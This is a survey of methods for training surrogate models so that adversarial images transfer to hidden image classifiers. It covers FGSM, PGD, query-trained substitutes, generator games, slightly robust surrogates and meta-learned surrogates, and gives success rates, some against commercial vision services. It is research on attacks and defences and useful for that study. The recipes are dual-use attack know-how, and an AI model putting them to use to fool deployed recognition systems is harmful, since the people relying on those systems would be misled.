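# Surrogate models trained to make adversarial examples transfer

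## Before 2021: surrogates used as they were found

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In image recognition, the change is usually too faint to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and showed pictures that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled as ostriches after small changes to the pixels. They also made a finding that matters more for security, that an image altered to mislead one network often misleads another, even when the second network has a different number of layers or was trained on an entirely separate set of images.

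Researchers call this transfer, and it lets an attacker fool a model they cannot see. The attacker computes the adversarial example on their own model, the surrogate, and then presents it to the hidden model, the target model. Until 2021, attackers used whatever model was available as the surrogate, usually an ordinary classifier trained for accuracy. Since then, researchers have trained or fine-tuned surrogates so that the examples computed on them transfer better.

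### The transfer setting

In the strict form of the problem, the attacker cannot see the target model's weights, architecture or gradients, and cannot query it. *Training Meta-Surrogate Model for Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Qin, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) sets these conditions but gives the attacker the target's training dataset and one or more classifiers that may have been trained on it too. This is a generous assumption, because a real target's training data may be private. Google, for instance, trained its Cloud Vision service on large amounts of its own data, as *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out, and outsiders do not have that data. In the usual experiment, though, the surrogate and target are trained on the same public dataset, such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

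When the attacker trains the surrogate, the outputs or losses of a supervising model guide the training. The supervising model is a fixed model that the attacker also has. The target model is used only for testing, not for training. Names vary between papers. Some use "source model" for the surrogate, while Qin and colleagues use it for the supervising models.

### How an attacker computes the example

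The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness of neural networks to their nearly linear behaviour. Take a linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. If every input moves by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. No single pixel has changed by more than ε, yet the total grows with the number of pixels, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The same reasoning applied to the loss $L$ of a whole network gives the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

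$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $\nabla_x L$ the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels. Linearity is also one explanation for transfer. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, gives the example of two logistic regression models trained on different subsets of a collection of handwritten 3s and 7s. The models learned similar weights, so they have similar adversarial examples.

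Real networks are not linear, and one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The step size is α, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection, which moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the limit. This limit, ε, is the perturbation budget. Much of the work on ImageNet sets it at 16 on the scale of 0 to 255, so a pixel of brightness 100 may end anywhere from 84 to 116. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. PGD remains the standard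 benchmark for defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). But the conjecture covers only the model on which the attacker computes the gradients, not how well the attack works on a second network.

For the second network the measure is the transfer success rate. In an untargeted attack, which seeks any wrong label, it is the share of images that the target model $G$ classified correctly before the change and misclassifies after it:

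$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\#\{i : G(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } G(x_i^{adv})\neq y_i\}}{\#\{i : G(x_i)=y_i\}}$$

Qin and colleagues count this way. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, also require the surrogate to classify the original image correctly and the altered one incorrectly. Other papers report the target's plain error rate, which includes images it would have misclassified anyway. Figures from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even at the same budget.

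### What an ordinary surrogate achieves

In *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested plain PGD on unmodified surrogates as a baseline for their distribution-relevant attack, which fine-tunes the surrogate's gradients toward the data distribution. They ran ten steps of 2/255, with ε set at 16/255, on 5,000 ImageNet validation images that all the surrogates classified correctly. Examples made on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, fooled Inception-ResNet-V2, another convolutional network, 17.60% of the time and ViT-B/16 3.82% of the time. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them through attention instead of convolution.

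The same experiment with other surrogates gives the following success rates, in per cent:

| Surrogate | VGG19 | SENet-154 | Inception-V3 | Inception-ResNet-V2 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.00 | 24.78 | 20.86 | 17.60 | 3.82 |
| ResNet-152 | 49.32 | 26.32 | 23.50 | 18.72 | 5.10 |
| DenseNet-121 | 56.78 | 31.46 | 24.92 | 20.64 | 4.62 |
| DenseNet-201 | 57.76 | 40.60 | 33.80 | 23.80 | 6.54 |

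With the same attack, budget and images, examples from DenseNet-201 fooled SENet-154 and Inception-V3 more than one and a half times as often as examples from ResNet-50, so the choice of surrogate matters a good deal. It also matters how closely the surrogate and target are related. Examples from DenseNet-201 fooled DenseNet-121, a smaller model from the same family, 83.06% of the time. No surrogate in the table fooled the transformer often. Even these low rates may slightly overstate the attack's success, because Zhu and colleagues chose images that the surrogates classified correctly, and some targets may have misclassified some of those images even without the attack.

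One way to improve transfer is to change the attack and keep the surrogate as it is. Momentum carries earlier gradients into each new step, input transformations such as random resizing and padding vary the image before each gradient is computed, and an ensemble attack uses several surrogates at once. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Zhu and colleagues measured success rates of 25.26% with momentum and 27.12% with random resizing against Inception-ResNet-V2, and 13.34% and 7.12% against ViT-B/16. Ensembles had limited success with targeted attacks, which are harder because the model must output one particular wrong label. According to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, only 18% of the targeted examples that Liu and colleagues computed on an ensemble transferred to the commercial service Clarifai.

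The other remedy is to change the model. Before 2021, at least two lines of work had trained a network for use in an attack, but neither aimed to produce a surrogate whose adversarial examples transfer without queries to the target.

### Substitutes trained by queries

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, let the attacker ask the target model for labels. Their attacker has no large training set and sees only the single label that the target returns for each input. The procedure, which they tried mostly on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, runs in rounds:

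1. The attacker gathers a small set of images, for instance ten of each digit.
2. The attacker sends them to the target model and records its labels.
3. The attacker trains a local network, the substitute $F$, on those images and labels.
4. For each image $x$ the attacker makes a new one, $x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)])$, where $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the label that the target returned and $J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]$ is the derivative of the substitute's output for that label with respect to the pixels. The enlarged set goes back to step 2.

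Step 4 places the new queries where the substitute's output changes quickly, because its decision boundary most needs correcting there. When the queries came from random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn. The set doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The attacker then runs FGSM on the substitute and submits the resulting images to the target.

Papernot and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier that the online service MetaMind trained automatically from data they uploaded. A substitute that began with 150 MNIST images reached only 81.20% accuracy on the digits, yet the MetaMind model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples computed on it. A substitute that began with 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad reached 67.00% accuracy, and 78.72% of its adversarial examples transferred. Classifiers that they trained through Amazon's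 and Google's services misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%, respectively, of the adversarial examples computed on a logistic regression substitute after 800 queries. These rates are far higher than the ImageNet baseline, but the task was much easier. Digits are almost black and white, and the perturbation budget was 0.3 of the full pixel range, nearly five times the usual 16 out of 255.

In an experiment with German traffic signs, Papernot and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on the least accurate of three substitutes, at 60.12%, transferred as well as those made on the others or better. They concluded that a substitute's accuracy does not correlate strongly with transfer. A follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), extended the procedure to targets such as support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

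A substitute is trained to copy one particular target. The target is therefore also the supervising model, and an attacker who wants to fool a different system has to start the queries again. A surrogate trained for transfer gets no information from the target and has to work against models its maker has never seen. According to *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, an attacker who trains a model on their own data "relies somewhat on luck" for the transfer, whereas one who can query the target can work to improve the odds. Later work on surrogates tries to improve the odds when no queries are possible.

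### A generator trained against a classifier

Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, did away with queries. Their attacker knows only a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models to which the target belongs, for example all networks of a certain architecture, and has data similar to the target's training data. Two networks then play against each other. A generator $g$ takes an image and produces a perturbation within the budget. A classifier $f_c$ from the class $\mathcal{F}$ learns to label the perturbed images correctly all the same:

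$$\max_{g}\ \min_{f_c \in \mathcal{F}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_c(g(x,y,z)),\,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{ref}\big[L(f_c(x),\,y)\big]$$

The variable $z$ is random so that the generator can produce different perturbations of the same image. The second term keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary images. Without it, the generator would train against opponents that resist perturbations but do not resemble a working classifier. Bose and colleagues found that the strongest attacks required a non-zero λ.

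The game is appealing because it gives the attacker a worst-case guarantee. At equilibrium, the generator does as well as any generator can against the hardest classifier in the class, so the guarantee holds whichever member is the target. However, the proof requires a convex class of classifiers, which neural networks of a fixed architecture do not form. Bose and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the theorem as a reason to expect the training to work.

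It did work on small images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten classes of photographs, they played the game with a ResNet-18 classifier at a budget of about 8 out of 255 and measured error rates of 93.8% on VGG-16 and 88.4% on Inception-V3. The best attack computed on an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 77.4% and 85.8%. The gap was wider with VGG-16 as the starting architecture, at 94.1% against 64.1% on DenseNet-121. These rates count all errors, and the targets already misclassified between 6.8% and 13.1% of the unaltered images. All five architectures were convolutional networks trained on the same data. Against a classifier that Mądry's group had adversarially trained, meaning trained on adversarial examples made against it, the error rose only from 12.9% to 21.6%.

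At the end of the game, the attacker keeps the generator and discards the classifier it was trained against. Surrogate training instead produces a classifier for the attacker to run PGD on, with or without momentum or input transformations, so improvements to the attack and to the model can add up. The two approaches also differ in how much compute they need. Bose and colleagues left ImageNet as an open challenge, and Qin and colleagues compared their method with the generator only on CIFAR-10, partly because training the generator on a large dataset would have taken too much compute.

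### Smoothness and gradient similarity

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) connected transfer to two properties other than accuracy, the surrogate's complexity and its alignment with the target. In one of its illustrations, an example computed on a complex surrogate gets stuck in a local optimum specific to that model, while an example computed on a simpler surrogate fools both that surrogate and the target. Zhang and colleagues defined measurable versions of both properties.

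A model is smooth when its input gradient changes slowly as the pixels change. Zhang and colleagues measure this by the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, averaged over the data. A smaller value means a smoother model.

Gradient similarity describes how well the input gradients of two models align. It is the cosine of the angle between them,

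$$S = \frac{\nabla_x L_F \cdot \nabla_x L_G}{\lVert\nabla_x L_F\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_x L_G\rVert},$$

which equals 1 when the surrogate $F$ and the target $G$ have gradients in the same direction and 0 when the directions are at right angles.

An attacker can compute a surrogate's smoothness without access to the target. Computing its gradient similarity to the target requires the target's gradient, which is hidden, so the attacker can at most measure the surrogate's similarity to other models and hope that the target resembles them.

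There are hints in the earliest experiments that an unusual surrogate might beat an ordinary one, but the results are hard to interpret. Szegedy and colleagues included a linear digit classifier with an extreme penalty on large weights. Its adversarial examples fooled two small neural networks 48.1% and 47% of the time, compared with 20.3% and 6.6% for the examples those networks produced for each other. But its examples also needed more than twice the distortion. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one. Examples computed on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time, compared with 19.6% in the other direction. The adversarially trained network may have been a better surrogate or just a harder target, and a single pair of models is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

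## 2021: slightly robust surrogates

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested whether adversarial training makes a network a better surrogate. They trained ten ResNet-50s on ImageNet that differed only in their adversarial training: one had none, and the other nine used perturbation budgets from tiny to large. They then computed targeted adversarial examples on each network and tried them on the same targets. The best surrogates were those trained with small perturbation budgets.

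### A very small training budget

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each image within a certain distance:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon_{train}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is an attack in which PGD searches, at each training step, for the change δ that raises the loss most under the current weights. The outer minimum then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the changed image correctly. The training budget $\varepsilon_{train}$ limits δ and is separate from the perturbation budget ε, which later limits the finished adversarial example. Springer and colleagues measure the training budget by the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes, with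 pixel values running from 0 to 1. They used budgets of 0 (ordinary training), 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5, and they call networks trained with budgets from roughly 0.03 to 1 "slightly robust".

These numbers are very small. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image, a change of length 0.1 moves each value by about 0.07 on the scale of 0 to 255. The attack that Springer and colleagues ran on the surrogates could move every value by 16, for a total length of about 24. Training at 0.1 therefore gives the surrogate little protection against the attack, but it is useful because of its effect on the gradients.

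Adversarial training on ImageNet takes a lot of compute because every training step includes an attack. Springer and colleagues avoided this by downloading networks that another group had already trained and published, which is why all their ImageNet surrogates are ResNet-50s.

### Where transfer peaks

For the test they drew 1,000 validation images, each from a different class, and assigned each one a wrong class at random for the target model to output. The attack ran for 300 steps and combined momentum, random resizing and a blur applied to the gradient. Its loss was the logit of the assigned class, meaning the raw score that the network gives a class before converting scores to probabilities. The targeted success rates, in per cent, were as follows:

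| Target model | Training budget 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| ResNet50-V2 | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| Inception-V3 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

The first five targets are convolutional networks and the last two are transformers. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions and classifies an image by comparing it with the class names. Success against the convolutional targets peaked at a training budget of about 0.1, and success against the transformers peaked at a larger budget. Past the peak, success kept falling as the training budget rose, including above 1.

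A budget of 0.1 is not always best, though. When Springer and colleagues replaced the logit loss with cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, the surrogate trained at 1 beat the one trained at 0.1 against six of the eight convolutional targets they tested. Against ResNet50-V2, the success rates were 66.6% and 45.8%, respectively. The best budget also depends on whether the target is defended, so an attacker who knows nothing about the target has to compromise. Against networks adversarially trained at a budget of 3, examples from the ordinary surrogate hardly transferred, and success rose with the surrogate's training budget.

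Springer and colleagues attribute the peak to the features that networks rely on. They altered each of 990 images until the surrogate's second-to-last layer responded to it almost as it did to one of ten other images. They then measured the cosine similarity between the target's second-to-last-layer responses to the altered image and to the image it was meant to imitate. For ResNet50-V2, the average similarity was 0.284 with the ordinary surrogate, 0.497 at a training budget of 0.1 and 0.321 at 5. For ViT, it rose from 0.066 to 0.206, then fell to 0.086. They conclude that two ordinary networks may have few features in common, while a slightly robust network has features that overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested. They speculate that at large budgets the surrogate does not use many fragile features on which ordinary targets still depend, so an attack on the surrogate does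 not alter those features.

The two curves have much the same shape. But the similarity of responses is itself a kind of transfer, measured one layer earlier, so it is better evidence of what transfers than of why transfer happens.

### Smoother gradients, shifted data

Zhang and colleagues explain how transfer varies with the training budget through the surrogate's smoothness and the similarity of its gradients to the target's. The adversarial loss is the ordinary loss plus the amount by which the worst permitted change to the image raises it. If the image sits at a local minimum of the loss, this increase is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma\varepsilon_{train}^2$, where σ is the dominant eigenvalue that measures smoothness, so adversarial training penalises curvature and makes the surrogate smoother. But the surrogate also learns from altered images, some of which lie outside the set of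 natural pictures, and a larger budget allows more of these. Its training data therefore shift away from the target's, and its gradients align less well with the target's. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they found that smoothness improved steeply at small budgets and then levelled off, while gradient similarity kept declining. On this account, transfer rises with the budget until smoothness has almost stopped improving, then falls as gradient similarity continues to decline.

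To test whether shifted training data really cost gradient similarity, they shifted the data in four ways that involve no adversarial examples:

- Mixup blends two images and their labels.
- CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion.
- Cutout blanks out a random region and keeps the label.
- Label smoothing keeps the image and moves some of the label's probability to the other classes.

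The researchers trained surrogates with Mixup, CutMix, Cutout and label smoothing, at five strengths of each, and compared their gradients with those of several ordinarily trained targets. Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing reduced gradient similarity considerably on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. Cutout reduced it slightly on CIFAR-10 and made little difference on ImageNette. With a ResNet-18 surrogate and a VGG16 target on CIFAR-10, the similarity was 0.141 after ordinary training. CutMix and Mixup each lowered it by about 0.105, label smoothing by 0.094 and Cutout by 0.038. Adversarial training with a tiny perturbation budget lowered it by only 0.002.

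Label smoothing is the most informative of the four because it made the surrogates smoother and still hurt transfer, so smoothness alone is evidently not enough to improve transfer. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, untargeted success against VGG16 was 71.4% with an ordinary surrogate and 46.8% with the strongest label smoothing. The experiment gives less support to the specific claim about adversarial training, because adversarial training changes the images and keeps the labels, as does Cutout, which hurt transfer the least.

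The explanation also implies that the best amount of adversarial training depends on how far the attack can move the image. For a small change, the direction only has to be right at the starting point, but for a large one it has to stay right along the way, and smoothness helps with that. With a ResNet-50 target on CIFAR-10, the correlation between gradient similarity and success fell from 0.91 at a perturbation budget of 4/255 to 0.76 at 16/255, while the correlation between smoothness and success rose from 0.54 to 0.75.

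Zhang and colleagues saw the same dependence on three commercial image-recognition services, whose architectures and training data outsiders do not know. They attacked them with examples from ImageNette surrogates and measured these untargeted success rates, in per cent:

| Service | Perturbation budget | Ordinary surrogate | Training budget 1 | Training budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8/255 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
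| Amazon | 16/255 | 13.4 | 24.0 | 16.0 |
| Baidu | 8/255 | 30.0 | 38.2 | 22.2 |
| Baidu | 16/255 | 53.8 | 60.4 | 53.4 |
| Alibaba | 8/255 | 18.6 | 35.0 | 15.6 |
| Alibaba | 16/255 | 52.2 | 82.6 | 60.0 |

The surrogate trained at 1 did best in every row, though its lead on Amazon's service at 8/255 was negligible. The surrogate trained at 5 was worse than an ordinary one on all three services at 8/255, but at 16/255 it was better on two and about the same on the third.

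If smoothness helps and shifted data hurt, then smoothing the surrogate without changing the data should work better. Zhang and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty on the derivatives of the network's output scores with respect to the pixels. Untargeted attacks on VGG16 on ImageNette, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, succeeded 28.7% of the time with the ordinary surrogate, 52.1% with the adversarially trained one and 68.5% with the penalty. Success rose to 76.6% when they combined the penalty with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to find weights whose close neighbours also have a low loss. The comparison includes only one adversarially trained surrogate, so one with a better-chosen training budget might have narrowed the gap.

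### Two results that seem to disagree

Two more recent studies appear to give opposite answers on whether robustness helps a surrogate. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that it does. Their surrogates were four small networks, three convolutional and one a vision transformer, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. The targets were eight larger networks, also in both versions. They made adversarial examples from 2,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and recorded how many the targets still classified correctly, in per cent:

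| Surrogates | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16 | 26.58 |
| Standard | 48.09 | 32.88 |

Lower accuracy means better transfer, so the adversarially trained surrogates did better in both columns. The gain is large against adversarially trained targets but only about six points against standard ones. Part of that smaller gain may come from differences in data augmentation. Awad and colleagues downloaded the standard models but trained the robust ones themselves, without augmentation for the convolutional networks. If the downloaded models were trained with augmentation such as Mixup, that alone could have made them weaker surrogates.

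Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found no correlation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its adversarial examples transfer. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong standard attack, divided the ranking into ten equal groups and drew one model at random from each. They used each of these ten as a surrogate against all the other defended models, with nine attacks. The correlation ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack.

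This does not contradict Awad and colleagues, who compared defended surrogates with undefended ones. Fenaux and colleagues compared ten defended surrogates with each other and included no undefended model. Their ranking is also not strong evidence that the degree of robustness is irrelevant. With only ten surrogates, a correlation of 0.5 could be chance or a real effect. A correlation coefficient also measures only how closely the data follow a straight line. If transfer rises with robustness and then falls, as Springer and colleagues found, the coefficient can be near zero even though robustness matters a great deal.

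The two studies do disagree about undefended targets. In their main experiment, Fenaux and colleagues compared defended surrogates with undefended ones. The defended surrogates did better against defended targets, as Awad and colleagues also found, but far worse against undefended targets. On CIFAR-10, the average error of undefended targets was 77.41% with undefended surrogates and between 20.70% and 28.21% with the three defended ones. On ImageNet, it was 57.43% with undefended surrogates and between 29.58% and 32.38% with defended ones, but the targets already misclassified 24.22% of the unaltered images.

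The most likely reason is that the defended models in the two studies are robust to different degrees. Awad and colleagues trained theirs against changes of at most 2/255 per pixel, which gives only light protection. Their DenseNet-121 classified 63.5% of unaltered images correctly and 8.1% after a PGD attack at 5/255. Fenaux and colleagues took theirs from RobustBench, a public benchmark that ranks defences by how well they withstand changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues do not state these models' training budgets, so the explanation is an inference, but it fits the fall that Springer and colleagues saw at large training budgets.

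One of the nine attacks gives similar evidence. It first trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, without adversarial examples, which Fenaux and colleagues suspect makes a defended model less robust. With the most robust of their three defended CIFAR-10 surrogates, this attack raised the error of undefended targets to 95.48%, while none of the other eight exceeded 33%. But the perturbation budgets also differ between the two studies. Fenaux and colleagues attacked ImageNet models at 4/255 and Awad and colleagues at 16/255, and a loss of gradient similarity hurts transfer most when the budget is small. The two studies' results are not enough to separate these causes.

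### A baseline for costlier methods

An attacker using this recipe has only one number to choose, needs no supervising model and can keep their existing attack. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the attacker does not have to train anything, because the weights are public. Replacing the ordinary ResNet-50 with the one trained at 0.1 raised targeted success against ResNet50-V2 by 49 percentage points.

A more elaborate method that reports only its gain over an ordinary classifier may therefore be no better than a slightly robust model that anyone can download for free. In a fair test, both surrogates use the same architecture, attack and perturbation budget. The budget used in the slightly robust surrogate's adversarial training is also fixed before anyone sees the results on the targets. The best value differs between convolutional networks, transformers and defended models, and a real attacker would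 not know which of these they were facing.

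## 2021 onward: meta-learning a surrogate against a set of fixed models

Adversarial training makes a network resist attacks on itself and improves transfer as a side effect. The Meta-Transfer Attack, which Qin and colleagues proposed in 2021, trains the surrogate for transfer directly. The attacker uses the surrogate to create adversarial images, tests them on a set of fixed supervising models, and adjusts the surrogate's weights so that the next images will fool those models more often.

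The 2023 conference version by Qin and colleagues has stronger baselines than their 2021 preprint, and some of its results are very different.

### A surrogate judged by its attacks

Let $M_\theta$ be the surrogate with weights θ, $F_1$ to $F_N$ the supervising models, and $A(M_\theta, x, y)$ the adversarial example that an attack on the surrogate produces from image $x$ with label $y$. The training objective is

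$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(F_i(A(M_\theta, x, y)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

There are two optimisations here, one inside the other. The inner one is the attack, which changes the pixels and leaves the weights alone. The outer one changes the weights so that the attack ends somewhere more useful. This is why Qin and colleagues call it meta-learning, and they call the trained network a meta-surrogate model. One training step runs as follows:

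1. Take a batch of images and their labels.
2. Attack the surrogate for $T$ steps, keeping a record of every step.
3. Give the altered images to each supervising model and add up the losses.
4. Work out how this sum depends on each of the surrogate's weights, and move the weights in the direction that raises it.

After training, the attacker no longer needs the supervising models and can run ordinary PGD on the surrogate. An ensemble attack instead computes gradients on those extra models for every image it alters, so the finished image is fitted to them and may not fool any others. During training, the Meta-Transfer Attack computes gradients on the surrogate alone and tests the resulting images on the supervising models, so each training step simulates a transfer attack.

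The objective has no term that rewards the surrogate for classifying images correctly. Bose and colleagues needed such a term because the classifier in their game was the opponent and had to resemble a real one. Here the supervising models are already real classifiers, and the surrogate only has to supply gradients. A network that mislabelled every image could still be a perfect surrogate under this objective if its gradients led to images that fooled the supervising models.

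### Why the sign function blocks learning

Step 4 is the difficult one. Take the simplest case, with one supervising model $F$ and an attack of a single step. Let $g$ be the surrogate's input gradient, $s$ the function that turns it into a change of the image, and $\varepsilon_c$ the step size, so that $x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon_c\, s(g)$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta L(F(x^{adv}),y) = \varepsilon_c \cdot \nabla_{x^{adv}} L(F(x^{adv}),y)\cdot \frac{\partial s(g)}{\partial g}\cdot\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}$$

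The gradient of $L(F(x^{adv}),y)$ on the right shows which pixel changes would increase the supervising model's loss. The last factor is the derivative of the surrogate's input gradient $g$ with respect to the surrogate's weights. Since $g$ is already a derivative with respect to the pixels, this factor is a second-order derivative, which common deep-learning libraries can compute.

In FGSM and PGD, $s$ is the sign function, which is flat everywhere except at zero. If a pixel's gradient is 0.3 and a change in the weights makes it 0.31, the sign is +1 both times and the image stays the same. The middle factor, the derivative of $s$, is therefore zero, which makes the whole product zero and gives the surrogate no training signal.

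Qin and colleagues therefore train with a smoothed step, which they call Customized PGD:

$$g_{ens} = \frac{g}{\sum|g|} + 0.01\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\Big(\frac{g}{\mathrm{mean}|g|}\Big) + 0.01\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

Each of the $T$ steps adds $\frac{\varepsilon_c}{T}\,g_{ens}$ to the image. The first term of $g_{ens}$ is the gradient, scaled so that its absolute values add up to 1. The second uses the arctangent as a soft version of the sign function, and dividing by the mean keeps most pixels in the range where the arctangent still bends. The third is the sign itself, which contributes nothing to learning but ensures that every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by some minimum amount.

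For an image of two pixels with gradient (0.3, −0.1), the absolute values add up to 0.4, so the first term is (0.75, −0.25). Their mean is 0.2, so the arctangent acts on (1.5, −0.5) and the second term is about (0.0063, −0.0030). The third term is (0.01, −0.01). The sum is about (0.766, −0.263), where PGD would have given (1, −1). If the weights now change so that the gradient becomes (0.31, −0.1), the smoothed step becomes about (0.772, −0.257). This changes the image, and the supervising model's loss can measure whether the change is an improvement.

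A two-pixel example misrepresents the proportions, however, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. At a pixel whose gradient is exactly average, the first term is 1/3,072, or about 0.0003, while the arctangent term is 0.005 and the sign term is 0.01. The two terms with small coefficients therefore make up nearly the whole step. The arctangent term also accounts for most of the learning. At the same average pixel, it responds about ten times as strongly to a change in the gradient as the first term does. The first term responds more strongly only where the gradient exceeds roughly four times the average.

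An ablation on CIFAR-10 fits this arithmetic. When Qin and colleagues removed the arctangent term and enlarged $\varepsilon_c$ to make up for the smaller step, the attack's success rate fell from 91.8% to 70.0% against MobileNet-V3 and from 94.9% to 58.5% against one version of SqueezeNet, both compact convolutional networks. Removing the sign term lowered the rate by less than two points against either network.

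With more than one attack step, each step starts from an image that already depends on the surrogate's weights, so the derivative has to run back through all the steps. This is called "unrolling" the attack, and it takes more compute and memory than ordinary training, which computes one gradient per batch. A surrogate trained with seven unrolled steps needs seven input gradients, then an evaluation by every supervising model, then a pass back through the entire chain, with all the intermediate results kept in memory until that pass is done.

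### Results on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues used eight supervising models: three ResNets, three SeResNets (ResNets that also learn how much weight to give each channel), MobileNet-V1 and MobileNet-V2. They trained a small surrogate, ResNet-13, for 60 epochs with seven unrolled steps and a batch size of 64.

The step size $\varepsilon_c$ started at 1,600 and shrank by a tenth every 4,000 iterations. It is much larger than a perturbation budget because it multiplies the tiny values of $g_{ens}$. At the start, a pixel whose gradient had average magnitude and kept the same sign for all seven steps would move by about 25 on the scale of 0 to 255. After sixty epochs, or about 47,000 iterations, $\varepsilon_c$ is near 500 and the same pixel would move by about 8. Early in training, the changes are therefore larger than the finished attack is allowed to make, but they are smaller by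 the end.

For the test, the attack on the surrogate was plain PGD with ten steps and a perturbation budget of 15. Qin and colleagues gave the baselines the same budget and number of steps. The baselines that attack existing models directly used all eight supervising models at once, by averaging their output scores, so every method had the same models at its disposal. The success rates, in per cent, were:

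| Target model | Momentum | IR | MGAA | Adversarial Example Games | Meta-Transfer Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3 | 70.2 | 59.3 | 71.0 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| ShuffleNet-V1 | 85.6 | 77.9 | 74.3 | 92.5 | 98.4 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 72.6 | 62.5 | 69.7 | 85.8 | 90.9 |
| SqueezeNet-A | 83.7 | 71.6 | 84.3 | 91.3 | 94.9 |
| SqueezeNet-B | 83.0 | 69.1 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 93.8 |
| ResNet-34, adversarially trained | 28.6 | 21.7 | 55.2 | 62.5 | 56.1 |
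| SeResNet-50, adversarially trained | 38.0 | 23.2 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 58.8 |
| FAST | 15.9 | 11.5 | 17.9 | 17.3 | 17.0 |

IR is an attack that discourages dependence between the changes to different pixels. MGAA also uses meta-learning, but it alters the attack and trains no model. At each step, it samples a few of the available models and simulates transferring an attack from some of them to another. Adversarial Example Games is Bose and colleagues' generator. FAST is an adversarially trained network from RobustBench.

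Against the five undefended targets, attacking the trained surrogate gives success rates 10 to 22 points higher than running the momentum attack on the supervising models. This comparison isolates the value of training fairly well, since the attack on the surrogate is plain PGD. The lead over Adversarial Example Games is much smaller, at 1 to 6 points, and depends on the surrogate's architecture. With a small DenseNet in place of ResNet-13, success against MobileNet-V3 was 86.9%, and the Adversarial Example Games generator did better on five of the eight targets. Qin and colleagues conclude that their method beats the baselines with various backbones (surrogate architectures). On the undefended targets, that holds against momentum, IR and MGAA, but not against the generator.

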